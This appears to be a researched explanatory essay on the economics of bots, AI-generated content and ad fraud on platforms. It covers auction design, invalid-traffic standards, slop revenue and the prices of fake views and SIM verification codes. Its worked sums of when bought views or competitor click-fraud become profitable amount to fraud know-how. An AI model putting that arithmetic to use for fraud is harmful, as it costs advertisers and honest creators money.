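# Bots making, moderating and consuming online content: the economics of a closed loop on advertising platforms

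## What the loop is and how money moves through online advertising

Advertising pays for much of the free web. Companies buy space beside posts, articles and videos, and pay according to how often an ad appears, is clicked or is followed by a sale. Software can now write the posts as well as view and click on them. A *bot* is software that posts, views, clicks or requests pages without a person doing each action. Platforms also rely on *automated moderation*, which is software that decides whether to remove, restrict, label or leave up content and accounts. Together they make possible a closed loop in which software makes content, automated moderation judges it, bots consume it, and someone collects the money.

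One Facebook post shows how the loop could work. A page owner in Vietnam asks an image generator for a boy beside a sand sculpture and adds the caption "made it with my own hands". Facebook's classifier, a program that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden, detects no nudity or violence and leaves the picture up. Bot accounts like it and comment on it. The recommendation system treats the likes as a sign of interest and puts the picture into more feeds. Facebook places an ad for running shoes beside it. The shoe company pays Meta, Facebook's owner, for showing the ad, and Meta passes a share to the page owner.

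The shoe company and the classifier's verdict are invented. The other steps follow the journalist James Ball's account in Prospect, *Is anyone out there?* (2024), which describes the web as falling to an automated ad-fraud system in which "whether or not any human sees any of it is entirely irrelevant". That may be true for the page owner and whoever sells the likes, but the shoe company, which supplies all the money in the chain, needs human customers. If its ads reach only bots, it gets no customers from them, and the loop lasts only until the company finds out and stops paying.

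### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early account of the loop is journalist Max Read's *How Much of the Internet Is Fake?* (2018), an essay for New York magazine. It starts with a criminal case in which US prosecutors accused eight people of taking $36 million from advertisers through two schemes, which security researchers named Methbot and 3ve. According to the indictments, the schemes used malware on 1.7 million computers to send fake visitors to empty websites that posed as publications like *Vogue* and *The Economist*. The bots imitated people by moving the cursor, clicking and gathering cookies (the small files sites use to recognise returning visitors). Read wrote that the ads were the only real part of this arrangement.

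Read also popularised a term from inside YouTube. For a time in 2013, bots made up half of the site's traffic, and employees feared that their fraud filter would start to treat bot behaviour as normal and flag humans. They called this hypothetical moment "the Inversion". Read used the term more broadly for a mood in which, as he told Spokane Public Radio (2018), real things start to seem fake and fake things take on the presence of the real. He wrote in the essay that he did not mean this "in some strict numerical sense", so it is a poor source for how much of the internet is fake. It is more useful on motive, because Read noticed that the money is usually real even when everything else is fake.

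In 2021 a user called IlluminatiPirate posted the "dead internet theory" on a forum named Agora Road, as Fortune (2025) recounts. The post cited Read's essay and added the claim that the US government was using AI to deceive the whole world. Kaitlyn Tiffany's *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True* (2021) brought the theory to a wide audience in The Atlantic. It opened with a string of near-identical tweets beginning "i hate texting", from accounts with similar profile pictures, which drew between 16,000 and 48,000 likes each. Either bots or teenagers copying a popular joke could produce that pattern. Two years later Robert Mariani, in The New Atlantis, called the theory a cross between a sincere conspiracy theory and an internet horror story, fun but "not true, at least not yet".

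By 2025, people who run large internet companies were repeating the theory. Fortune quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying he had never taken it seriously but now saw "a lot of LLM-run Twitter accounts" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system his company sells). Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, described an internet full of bots and "quasi-AI" posts.

The theory combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that governments or corporations coordinate to replace people with bots in order to steer the public. The second is economic and requires no coordination, since the page owner, the seller of likes and the ad network can each act for their own profit without having met. The economic claim can be tested, because if it is right, bots should gather where views or likes earn money and thin out where a platform stops paying or improves its filters.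 A scheme to control opinion would not necessarily follow advertising rates. None of these writers offers evidence of such a scheme, and a high count of automated traffic wouldn't be evidence of one, because much of that traffic comes from search engines and archives.

*The Dead Internet Theory* (Muzumdar, Cheemalapati and colleagues, 2025), a later academic survey, recasts the idea for social media as a feedback loop. Bots like, comment and share, which makes the site look busy. Real users then stay longer and see more ads, so the platform earns more and has reason to welcome more bot activity. The survey has no original data. It asserts that platforms themselves deploy such bots but gives no example, and it repeats the forum's accusations against governments alongside the better-founded points about revenue.

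Its mechanism still differs from Ball's, because Muzumdar and colleagues describe bots that draw in human users, while Ball describes bots that replace them. An advertiser might put up with the first for years because people still see its ads, but an audience of bots is worth nothing to it.

### Who handles the money

On a large platform such as Facebook or YouTube, one company owns the feed, sells the ad space, runs the auction, counts the views and pays creators out of the proceeds. On the open web, several firms split those jobs. The *publisher* owns the website. A selling platform offers the publisher's space, an *ad exchange* runs the auction for it, and a buying platform bids on behalf of the *advertiser*. A *verification firm* such as DoubleVerify or HUMAN checks whether the traffic was valid. The *user* is the person or bot that loaded the page. Most auctions happen inside the big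 platforms' own systems, with a "significant but smaller portion" on the open exchanges, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026). The council, a non-profit association of media companies, advertisers and agencies, audits how the industry counts its audiences.

The round numbers below illustrate how one dollar moves across the open web. An *impression* is one showing of an ad, and advertisers usually quote its price per thousand, or *CPM*. At a CPM of $5, the shoe company's dollar buys 200 impressions. The buying platform keeps 10 cents, the selling platform and the exchange keep 15 cents between them, and the publisher gets 75 cents. The verification firm bills separately.

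Suppose that 40 of the 200 impressions went to bots and that the filter recognises 30 of them. A filter's *detection rate* is the share of bot activity that it recognises and refuses to count or pay for, here 75%. The shoe company then pays for 170 impressions, or 85 cents, of which 80 cents is for impressions shown to people and five cents is for impressions shown to bots. Of those five cents, the publisher receives 3.75 and the middlemen, who charge a percentage, keep the rest. If the publisher sent the bots, it has earned 3.75 cents to set against the cost of running them. The shoe company's price per thousand human impressions has risen from $5 to about $5.31, which it could easily fail to notice.

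### What advertisers pay for

Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) point out in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* that internet advertising has no natural unit. Advertisers care about the cost of winning a customer, while sellers of ad space care about what they earn each time they show an ad. Payment schemes fall somewhere between these two measures, and bots can exploit each scheme in a different way.

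Payment per impression came first. From 1994 advertisers mostly paid a flat fee per thousand showings, under contracts that typically ran to a few thousand dollars a month. A bot only has to load the page to generate such a charge. Payment per click, or *CPC*, arrived in 1997 with GoTo, a search-advertising company later renamed Overture. The advertiser pays only when someone clicks, so a bot has to click as well, which is not much harder.

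Payment per sale is much harder to fake, since somebody has to buy something. In Amazon's Associates programme, the standard example, a website that sends shoppers to Amazon receives a percentage of what they spend. But a dishonest website can plant or alter cookies so that it appears to have sent a shopper who would have come anyway, and collect a commission it did not earn on a genuine sale.

Edelman and colleagues use *revenue sharing* for Amazon's scheme, in which the website takes a cut of the sale. On social media, the phrase usually means that the platform gives creators a cut of the money from ads shown beside their posts. Under this arrangement, a creator with a large fake audience can collect money without dealing with an advertiser.

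### How the auction sets the price

Auctions set most of these prices, and the classic form is the second-price auction. Suppose two shoe companies want the same click, which is worth $10 to one and $4 to the other, and each bids that amount. The $10 bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid of $4 (in practice a cent more). Neither company gains by bidding anything else. If the winner drops its bid to $3, it loses a click that would have left it $6 ahead. If the loser raises its bid to $11, it wins but pays $10 for a click worth $4 to it.

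Search engines sell several slots on a page, so they use a generalised version in which each advertiser pays the bid of the one below. Edelman and colleagues work through a case with bids of $10, $4 and $2, where the top slot draws 200 clicks an hour and the second draws 100. The top advertiser pays $4 a click, or $800 an hour, and the next pays $2 a click, or $200. Honest bidding is the best choice in this case, because moving to the second slot would cut the top advertiser's net gain from $1,200 an hour to $800. But it isn't always best. If the second slot drew 180 clicks, moving there would raise the net gain to $1,440, so the top advertiser would do better to bid low.

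The alternative is a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids. Overture began that way, and its customers quickly learned to raise their bids a cent at a time and to use bidding robots to do it. Automated buyers are almost as old as pay-per-click advertising. Google introduced the second-price design for search in February 2002, but later adopted first-price auctions for its Ad Manager exchange, which sells other publishers' space. Most digital ads still sell through "modified" second-price auctions, according to a report from the newspaper Mint on Magzter. Advertisers often don't know what the modifications are. In the Media Rating Council's *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026), Ben Hovaness of the ad agency OMD, who helped start the council's work on auctions, complained that buyers typically can't see "the rules of the game".

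Whatever the format, advertisers bid based on what they think a click or view is worth, so they have reason to bid less if they discover that some are fake.

### Invalid traffic

The advertising industry calls views and clicks that should not count *invalid traffic*. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) defines it as traffic that fails certain quality or completeness criteria, or that otherwise isn't legitimate traffic belonging in the counts. The definition doesn't depend on intent, and the council avoids the word "fraud" because, according to its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), fraud implies a motive that can't always be established.

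The standard divides invalid traffic into two classes according to how hard it is to find. *General invalid traffic* is what routine checks can catch: visits from data centres known for bots, crawlers on an industry list, browsers with no means of displaying an image, ads one pixel wide. *Sophisticated invalid traffic* takes advanced analysis, several sources of evidence or a lot of human work to identify. Examples are malware on someone's home computer, websites that misstate their address, ads stacked invisibly on top of one another, and bots that pass for ordinary users. Click farms belong here as well, although the clickers are people. They produce *fake engagement*, which covers both bots and people paid to imitate interest. (*Engagement* on its own means counted user actions such as views, clicks, likes, comments and watch time.)

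Every measurement firm accredited by the council must remove known general invalid traffic from the counts that advertisers pay on. For sophisticated invalid traffic, the council only "strongly" encourages detection in ordinary impression and click counts, so a count can meet the standard and still include the most elaborate bots. The council audits counts but not invoices, and it sets no rules for billing. The seller sometimes does the counting itself. Google, for example, measures both the clicks and the invalid clicks on its own ads, under the council's accreditation.

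In its 2025 memo, the Media Rating Council advises caution about blocking bots before an ad is shown, because blocking gives a bot's operator a clue about how the filter works. The council prefers to let the ad run and remove the impression from the count afterwards. Verification firms can supply lists of suspect addresses and devices before the auction, but the buying and selling platforms decide whether to consult them, so a bot that a firm has correctly identified can still be shown the ad.

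### Four kinds of bot

*Crawlers* request pages to index, archive or copy them. Many identify themselves, and most don't need the ads they receive. The council wrote its 2025 memo after the research firm Adalytics reported that ads were being served to bots, including HTTP Archive, which has been on the industry's list of known crawlers since 2013. HTTP Archive's ad impressions are invalid even though it isn't defrauding anyone.

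*Fraud bots* load pages and click on ads because someone gets paid when they do. They are designed to look human, as Methbot and 3ve were with their cursor movements and borrowed cookies.

*Social bots* run accounts that post, like, comment and follow. They may never interact with an ad themselves. They make a post look popular to a recommendation system or a person, which brings in money later, when the post appears in a feed with advertising. Some operate through hijacked accounts. Ball describes Facebook users who chat normally in their local groups while their accounts, without their knowledge, leave generic comments under thousands of AI-generated pictures.

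*AI agents* are bots built on a language model that carry out a task for a particular person or company, such as comparing prices. They fit the existing rules badly because, unlike a crawler, an agent looking for running shoes is acting for a customer, and an ad it takes into account might lead to a sale. In July 2026 the Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* listed ads seen by such "human-involved" agents among its "grey-areas". The council is writing new standards in phases and expects to finish in early 2027.

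### Three claims about the loop

Talk of a dead or dying internet tends to slide between claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the loop exists in some places, where bots consume machine-made content that automated moderation has let through and somebody collects advertising money for it. A few well-documented cases would establish this.

A stronger claim is that the loop makes up a large share of online activity. Testing this requires measurement, and the result depends on the measure used, because the automated share can be very different for page requests, ad impressions, likes and advertising dollars. Crawlers, for example, add many page requests but cost advertisers little if the filters work. The share of advertising dollars matters most for the economics.

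The strongest claim is *convergence*, which holds that a platform's own incentives push its activity towards being mostly automated. Data from a single point in time can't establish this, however many bots they show. For convergence to occur, a platform that earns money from engagement must gain more from tolerating bots than it loses when advertisers cut their bids and people leave, and this must stay true as the bots multiply.

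## Machine-made content and who pays for it

The loop needs somebody who finds it worthwhile to post machine-made content. A producer's profit on one item is the payment per thousand views, times the expected views in thousands, minus the cost of making and posting it. The item breaks even when

views = 1,000 × cost ÷ payment per thousand views.

### The break-even sum for a short video

The *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, covers YouTube in October 2025. "Slop" is the usual name for careless, low-quality AI material posted in bulk. The most-viewed channel it found, Bandar Apna Dost from India, had 2.07 billion views on a little over 500 videos, mainly of a realistic monkey in human situations. Kapwing estimated the channel's income at $4.25 million a year, or about $2.05 per thousand views. The equivalent figure for Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel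 whose 140 videos typically show cute pets defeating wild animals, is $2.00.

The two rates are so close because both are estimates of the same kind. Social Blade, a statistics site, multiplies a channel's views by an assumed range of rates, and Kapwing took the midpoint. Neither knows how much YouTube paid, if anything. The real rate could be a small fraction of $2, so the table below also uses 20 cents and 4 cents.

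*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, says companies spend "hundreds of dollars" on a human-written article. The table uses $300 for an item made by hand and an assumed 50 cents for a generated clip, including a minute of the producer's time.

| Payment per 1,000 views | Break-even views, 50-cent clip | Break-even views, $300 clip | 50-cent clips that one million-view hit pays for |
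|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 250 | 150,000 | 4,000 |
| $0.20 | 2,500 | 1.5 million | 400 |
| $0.04 | 12,500 | 7.5 million | 80 |

At $2 per thousand views, a producer who posts 4,000 generated clips can recover the cost if one reaches a million views and the rest get none. Someone who made 4,000 clips by hand with the same result would spend $1.2 million to earn $2,000. When clips cost almost nothing to make, producing more of them is a better investment than improving them. Generated images are even cheaper, at a cent each, and break even at 250 views on the lowest rate in the table.

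A new page doesn't need followers to reach people. Philip Di Salvo's essay *The audience of this post is the algorithm itself* (2025) cites researchers at Stanford and Georgetown who found Facebook promoting AI images to people who did not follow the pages that posted them. The essay takes its title from the journalist Jason Koebler, who says that the audience for slop is the algorithm. That describes how producers choose what to make, but they earn money only when the platform shows an item to an account and counts the view.

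### The schemes that pay

YouTube gives creators a share of the money from ads on their videos. For Shorts, its short vertical videos, it pools the ad money and divides part of it among creators according to views. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) puts the usual commission at platforms like YouTube and Meta at 30% to 45%.

Facebook used to pay invited creators bonuses for posts that did well. In October 2024 it began to merge those bonuses with its ad-share schemes into a single programme, which pays for photos and text posts as well as video. Under such a scheme, a generated picture like the boy with the sand sculpture can earn money without leading anyone to another site. (Made-for-advertising sites, which exist to show as many ads as possible to cheaply bought visitors, are the open web's version of the same business.)

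X started sharing ad money with its paying subscribers in 2023, at first based on the ads shown among the replies to their posts. This rewarded them for provoking replies, whether from people or bots. In November 2024 X switched to paying for engagement from other paying subscribers. This also changed the cost of faking an audience, since a bot's reply now counts only if somebody has bought the bot a subscription.

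TikTok pays through its Creator Rewards Program, which as of August 2026 required an account to have at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people talk about slop. A threshold like this keeps out casual users, but a mass poster can meet it with one hit among hundreds of failures. The study describes the large platforms as funding slop through such programmes while building their own AI tools.

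### Who earns, and what the rules changed

Among roughly 15,000 leading channels, the top 100 in each country, Kapwing found 278 that posted only slop. Together they had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated $117 million a year in revenue, the Daily Dot reported. That averages about $420,000 a channel, but a list of trending channels includes only successful ones. The calculation above predicts a great many unsuccessful channels for each of these, and nobody has counted them, so the average is a poor guide to what a newcomer should expect.

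Smaller operators earn money too. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public, *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025), features Mark Lawrence I Garilao, who uses generative AI to make videos about an adventurous kitten.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that in May 2025 four of the ten YouTube channels with the most subscribers used AI material in every video. The ranking probably counts subscribers gained that month, because the largest slop channel Kapwing found five months later had 5.95 million, far too few for an all-time top ten. The paper also reports that some of the channels showed signs of artificially inflated growth and views. Of these sources, it comes closest to describing the full loop, with machine-made videos and a partly fake audience on the same channel.

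YouTube and Facebook tightened their payment rules in July 2025. YouTube updated its guidelines on the 15th "to better identify mass-produced and repetitious content". Facebook announced that accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's posts would temporarily lose access to its payment programmes. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, later named "managing AI slop" as a priority for 2026. Neither company banned AI content from earning money. Mohan had told Wired that the proportion of AI in a video didn't matter and that "what's important is that it was done by a human being".

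Kapwing still found slop in the trending lists three months after YouTube's update. Some of the channels posting it may have stopped earning, but Social Blade would assign them an income either way.

The break-even sum gives a rough estimate of how strict a rule has to be. If YouTube refused to pay for nine out of ten slop videos that become hits, one hit at $2 per thousand views would pay on average for 400 clips instead of 4,000, and the business would survive. Closing the account hurts the producer more, because the producer loses the income from every later hit and has to qualify again from nothing.

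### Feeds and ads that the platforms generate

Platforms also supply machine-made content directly. OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an invite-only app for the US and Canada (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026, *Dream Machine*). In the same month Meta opened Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. People write most of the prompts for such feeds, so the feeds aren't fully automatic. Meta had come closer to full automation with AI characters that had their own Facebook and Instagram profiles, but it deleted them in January 2025 after users objected.

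Nearly two-thirds of people who post videos want to use AI to insert themselves into the content, according to a study commissioned by YouTube and described in *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). YouTube sells such tools, so it has an interest in showing demand for them.

A platform that generates its own videos has no creator to pay. If it normally keeps 30 to 45 cents of each ad dollar, a view of its own video earns it two to three times as much as a view of a creator's, before computing costs. It therefore has a reason to fill feeds with generated content, provided that people watch it as readily as they watch creators' videos.

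The ads can also be machine-made. Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max can write an ad's text, vary its images and choose which version each user sees. A shoe company might give one of these systems a product page and a budget, and its generated ad might appear beside a generated post. The company still pays for the ad and has to sell shoes to earn that money back.

### How much of the web is machine-made

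Three research groups have searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text written with AI. Their headline figures for 2026 are 50%, 24% and 10%.

Graphite's estimate of 50% is the highest because it covers only new articles. The agency sampled 55,400 English-language articles published between January 2020 and March 2026 and ran each through three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. The share of articles that were mostly AI-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

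Graphite ran the detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and each wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of them. It also had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed between 0.1% and 2% of these on average. Errors of that size would shift a 50% estimate by less than one percentage point. The bigger uncertainty is how well the detectors handle AI drafts that a person has rewritten, which Graphite did not test. Graphite's first study, which Axios reported in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), used a single detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, and produced estimates about three points higher.

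The 10% figure comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls. The sample includes many pages that predate ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its launch, the share in July 2026 was 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. The team used Open Pangram, a free detector, and checked it against the company's commercial model. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but two detectors that label nearly every page human will agree most of the time by chance. The Pew Research Center's methodology also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as 0.61 out of a possible 1.

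Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share at 24% for August 2026, give or take less than a percentage point. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and counted text that AI had edited as well as text it had written. They used a statistical model to correct the estimate for detector errors, measuring false alarms on early crawls, from before AI text was common, and misses on labelled test texts.

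That correction probably accounts for much of the gap with Pew, since both teams used Open Pangram on the same archive a month apart. Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages, so Pew's restriction to English can't explain the gap. Visokay's team also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, which Pew may have kept. If the test texts are easier or harder to recognise than real web pages, the 24% will be off by more than its narrow margin of error.

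The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite finds a plateau, while Visokay and colleagues find that growth sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year after January 2025. If AI kept producing 50% of new articles, its overall share would keep rising, but more and more slowly as it approached 50%. If both studies are right, something else must be adding to the growth, possibly shop and company pages, which Graphite excludes, or old pages that their owners have rewritten with AI.

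### Social media, and the difference between posting and being seen

The evidence for social media is thinner. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Pangram's estimate that 41% of LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI generation. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from concern about AI text.

For video, the most quoted numbers come from Kapwing's tests with new accounts. On YouTube in October 2025, 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21%) were AI-generated. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* put the figure for TikTok at 59% in May 2026. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a sample of 10,742 videos, but the 59% comes from the first 500 videos in a single account's feed, according to Net Influencer. Kapwing's staff labelled the videos by eye, without a detector, and published no error rate.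 Because feeds adapt to what a viewer lingers on, 500 videos from one account are much weaker evidence than 500 videos sampled independently.

*TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube* (Southern, 2026) bases its comparison on tests run seven months apart, while video generators were improving quickly. Established TikTok users may see something very different. When Kapwing looked at videos featured under popular tags, the slop rate was 1.6% in fitness, 1.5% in music and 1.3% in fashion, but 57.4% in videos aimed at children.

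A feed test measures what a platform shows, while Graphite's 50% is AI's share of newly published articles. On the open web, AI's share of search results is much lower. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) cites a separate Graphite analysis in which humans wrote 86% of the articles that appear in search results, which leaves 14% for AI. The comparison is rough because search results include articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite suspects that the plateau happened because publishers noticed how badly AI articles do in search.

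Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them, a fair proxy for prominence. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% in the bottom tier of small businesses and personal sites. The two lowest tiers contain 70.5% of pages and accounted for almost 79% of the increase in AI text since 2021.

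The break-even calculation shows that mass posting can be profitable even when almost every item fails, so a large share of uploads with a small share of views is to be expected. The share of views matters more to advertisers, but none of these studies measures how many of those views came from people.

### Does machine-made content drive out the rest?

The break-even calculation assumes a fixed number of views. But producers compete for the same attention, so views per item fall as more of them mass-post. Two economic models are attempts to predict the result.

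Chaimanowong's model, published in April 2026, considers a platform where everyone wants some version of the same thing, such as a picture of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Versions differ in breed, posture or background. Each creator can post one item at most. Working by hand costs c and yields exactly the version that the creator prefers. Using AI costs nothing, but yields a random draw from whatever mix the AI model tends to produce. The platform cannot tell the two apart. An item of version x earns its creator

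(1 − γ) × (p(x) ÷ q(x))^α

where γ is the platform's commission, p(x) is the demand for that version, q(x) is its supply, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly scarcity raises earnings. The platform earns most when supply matches demand for every version.

Chaimanowong first shows that no creator strictly prefers working by hand. Suppose the creators of one version, say Shiba Inus, did. They would all draw by hand, and stray AI pictures would add to the supply, so the supply of Shiba Inus would at least meet demand. Any version whose creators did not strictly prefer handwork would have to earn less, which means it would be oversupplied. But the platform has as many consumers as creators, so total supply can't exceed total demand. The only other possibility is that supply exactly matches demand for every version. Every version then earns the same, so creators choose AI, which is free.

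Some hand-drawn content can still survive. When the AI model produces too few Shiba Inus, scarcity raises what each picture of one earns until drawing one by hand is as profitable as a creator can expect using AI to be. Creators are then indifferent between the two, and some draw by hand.

The second result is that the mix of content is always distorted unless the AI model's output matches demand perfectly. If the mix were right, every version would earn the same, everyone would switch to AI, and the mix would become whatever the AI produces. Chaimanowong calls this result "AI-slop".

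The AI does not have to be good to replace all handmade content. In one worked example, the audience splits into two equal halves with different tastes, and a handmade item costs as much to make as it would earn in a balanced market. Handmade content disappears once about 14% of the AI's output is for the half that it serves badly.

These results depend most on the assumptions that consumers like an AI picture as much as a handmade one of the same version, and that creators cannot steer the AI towards a neglected taste. AI need not be free, as long as it is cheaper than handwork and still profitable. The model limits each creator to one item, which excludes mass posting, so it probably understates the volume of AI content. It also excludes bots, since all the "likes" that generate revenue come from consumers with real tastes.

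The platform loses from the distortion, so Chaimanowong suggests that it pay a bonus to any item whose earnings pass a threshold, however it was made. In a simulation, this raised the platform's profit from 0.781 to 0.806. With a lower threshold, which paid more creators, profit rose only to 0.789. When the AI retrained on the platform's content for ten rounds without bonuses, its output drifted between two clusters of taste, where there were few consumers. But the simulation sets the commission at 90%, at least double the real rates that Chaimanowong quotes, and a platform that keeps a smaller share has less to gain from paying for better content.

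An earlier model gives more hopeful results. In *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) account for the fact that AI learns from human work by setting the AI's output on a topic to a × s^b, where s is the total human output and b is between 0 and 1. Human creators and the AI split the topic's audience in proportion to their output, and the audience grows with human output at a diminishing rate.

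If people give up, the AI has less to learn from, and the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Suppose that with s units of human work, the AI produces 5 × s^0.5 units and the audience is 1,000 × s^0.3 views. With 100 units of human work, the AI produces 50 and each human unit draws about 27 views. With 25 units of human work, the AI produces 25 and each human unit draws about 53 views. Yao and colleagues prove that the competition has exactly one stable outcome when the AI's output grows with human work at least as fast as the audience does. They also find that humans and AI can coexist in a second version, where creators can use AI themselves at no cost.

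The weak point is the assumption that the AI's output falls as soon as people stop working. A real model keeps what it has learned, so creators who quit this year do little to weaken the AI this year. Chaimanowong's single-round model makes the opposite simplification by treating the AI as fixed. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) follows the competition over time and finds that human creation on each topic eventually stops, so creators can only delay that point and earn what they can. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) adds that good creators may cut their effort earlier, because AI lets their rivals benefit from it.

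Kim, Jin and Lee's 2026 study of the art site Pixiv, cited by Chaimanowong, found that creators who did not adopt AI lost the most attention from viewers.

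## Fake clicks, views and plays, and how they earn money

A producer whose clips fail to find an audience can buy one. Bots or hired clickers supply the views, and the purchase makes sense if the views earn more than they cost after filters have thrown some of them out. For each view, click or play,

profit = payment × (1 − detection rate) − cost.

Fraud stops being profitable when the detection rate reaches 1 − (cost ÷ payment). The shoe company's ad earns the publisher $3.75 per thousand impressions. If the filter catches 75% of bot impressions, a thousand of them earn about 94 cents, and the publisher profits if it can buy or generate them for less. If they cost 40 cents, the filter would have to catch about 89% of them to make the fraud unprofitable.

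About ten euros buys some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, according to a 2022 study cited in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* adds that the same money buys 10,000 likes. At that price, a thousand fake views cost roughly 12 US cents. The table compares this with the three payment rates used earlier for short videos.

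| Payment per 1,000 views | Detection rate at which bought views stop paying |
|---|---|
| $2.00 | about 94% |
| $0.20 | about 40% |
| $0.04 | a loss even with no filter |

Low pay per view protects a platform from bought views better than most filters could, but it also hurts honest creators. The real thresholds are probably lower than these, because a platform can add a view to the public counter without paying for it.

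Platforms can also raise a fraudster's costs by closing accounts. Suppose a fraudster runs its own fake accounts instead of buying views, and each account costs 10 cents. If an account makes 1,000 views before the platform closes it, the views cost 10 cents per thousand, or half of a 20-cent payment. If the platform closes it after 100 views, they cost a dollar per thousand. The fraud then loses money at the 20-cent rate but can still be profitable at the $2 rate.

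### Who buys fake engagement

Publishers have the simplest motive for faking traffic, since the page's owner gets the ad money. They do not have to run the bots themselves. Made-for-advertising sites already buy cheap traffic in bulk, and the seller can mix in bots with or without the site owner's knowledge.

Creators may buy fake engagement to be paid for the fake views or to get a better place in the feed. If 10,000 bought likes cost a little over ten dollars and push a video into more feeds, they pay for themselves after about 5,000 extra human views at $2 per thousand, or about 260,000 at 4 cents per thousand. The platform may delete the likes a week later, but the creator keeps the money because people really watched the video. A filter has to remove the likes quickly to prevent this.

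Competitors are a third group that may use fake clicks. A competitor could set bots to click on the shoe company's search ads. At $4 a click, 50 clicks that escape the filter use up a daily budget of $200, and the ad disappears until the next day. The competitor earns nothing directly from the clicks, but it may gain sales or cheaper ad slots. Even if the shoe company got its $200 refunded at the end of the month, it would still have missed customers while its ad was down.

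Sellers of followers, likes and plays earn their income from people who want to look popular, so a platform's refusal to pay for fake views doesn't directly reduce it. Some fake engagement would therefore survive even if advertisers never paid for any of it. In music, some of these sellers advertise openly. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025), published in the magazine of the World Intellectual Property Organization, describes how they present fake plays as a legitimate way for musicians to build a following.

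### Servers, infected computers and phone farms

The cheapest way to run bots is on a rented server in a data centre. Malware can run them on home computers instead, using the owners' machines, electricity and internet connections without their knowledge. Phone farms are racks of real handsets that a few workers or a control program operate. Some firms rent out household internet connections for bots to use, sometimes without the householder's consent.

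The two schemes that Max Read described in 2018 show what such equipment could earn. That November, US prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed the indictment, which alleged that the Methbot group rented more than 1,900 data-centre servers between September 2014 and December 2016. The servers loaded ads on fake pages under the names of more than 5,000 real websites, and businesses paid more than $7 million for those ads. The 3ve group used the 1.7 million infected computers from December 2015 to October 2018, and businesses paid more than $29 million. That is about $17 per computer before the group's own costs, which is why a botnet of this kind needs so many machines.

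Prosecutors' totals are far lower than the estimates that first made the schemes famous. When the security firm White Ops, now called HUMAN, exposed Methbot in December 2016, it estimated that the scheme was taking $3 million to $5 million a day. At that rate, Methbot would have passed the prosecutors' total of $7 million within three days. White Ops multiplied an estimated number of daily video-ad views by a typical price, whereas prosecutors counted money they could show businesses had paid. Estimates like White Ops's often come from firms that sell fraud protection, and they are best read as upper limits.

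A jury convicted Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

### What a fake account costs

Most platforms text a code to each new user, so every fake account needs a phone number. Vendors keep banks of SIM cards and sell the codes they receive. The Cambridge index collects these vendors' prices and stock levels for more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science* by the index's creators, analyses the data for the year to July 2025.

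Prices vary far more by country than by platform. The average code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and photo-ID rules apply, but 26 cents in the US, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia. Across all countries, codes for Meta averaged 8 cents, those for X and Instagram 10 cents, TikTok 11 cents and Amazon 12 cents.

These are asking prices for a code, which may not produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At the lower rate, a buyer who pays for failed codes needs nearly five per account, or about $1.24 at the average US price. At $2 per thousand views, the account would recover that cost after 620 paid views.

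Some of the demand has nothing to do with advertising. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. Both apps show users' phone numbers, so a campaign to influence voters needs local numbers. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily address voters in another. The price rises are the best evidence in these data that some buyers want political influence, though they don't identify those buyers.

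### How a shared royalty pool rewards fake plays

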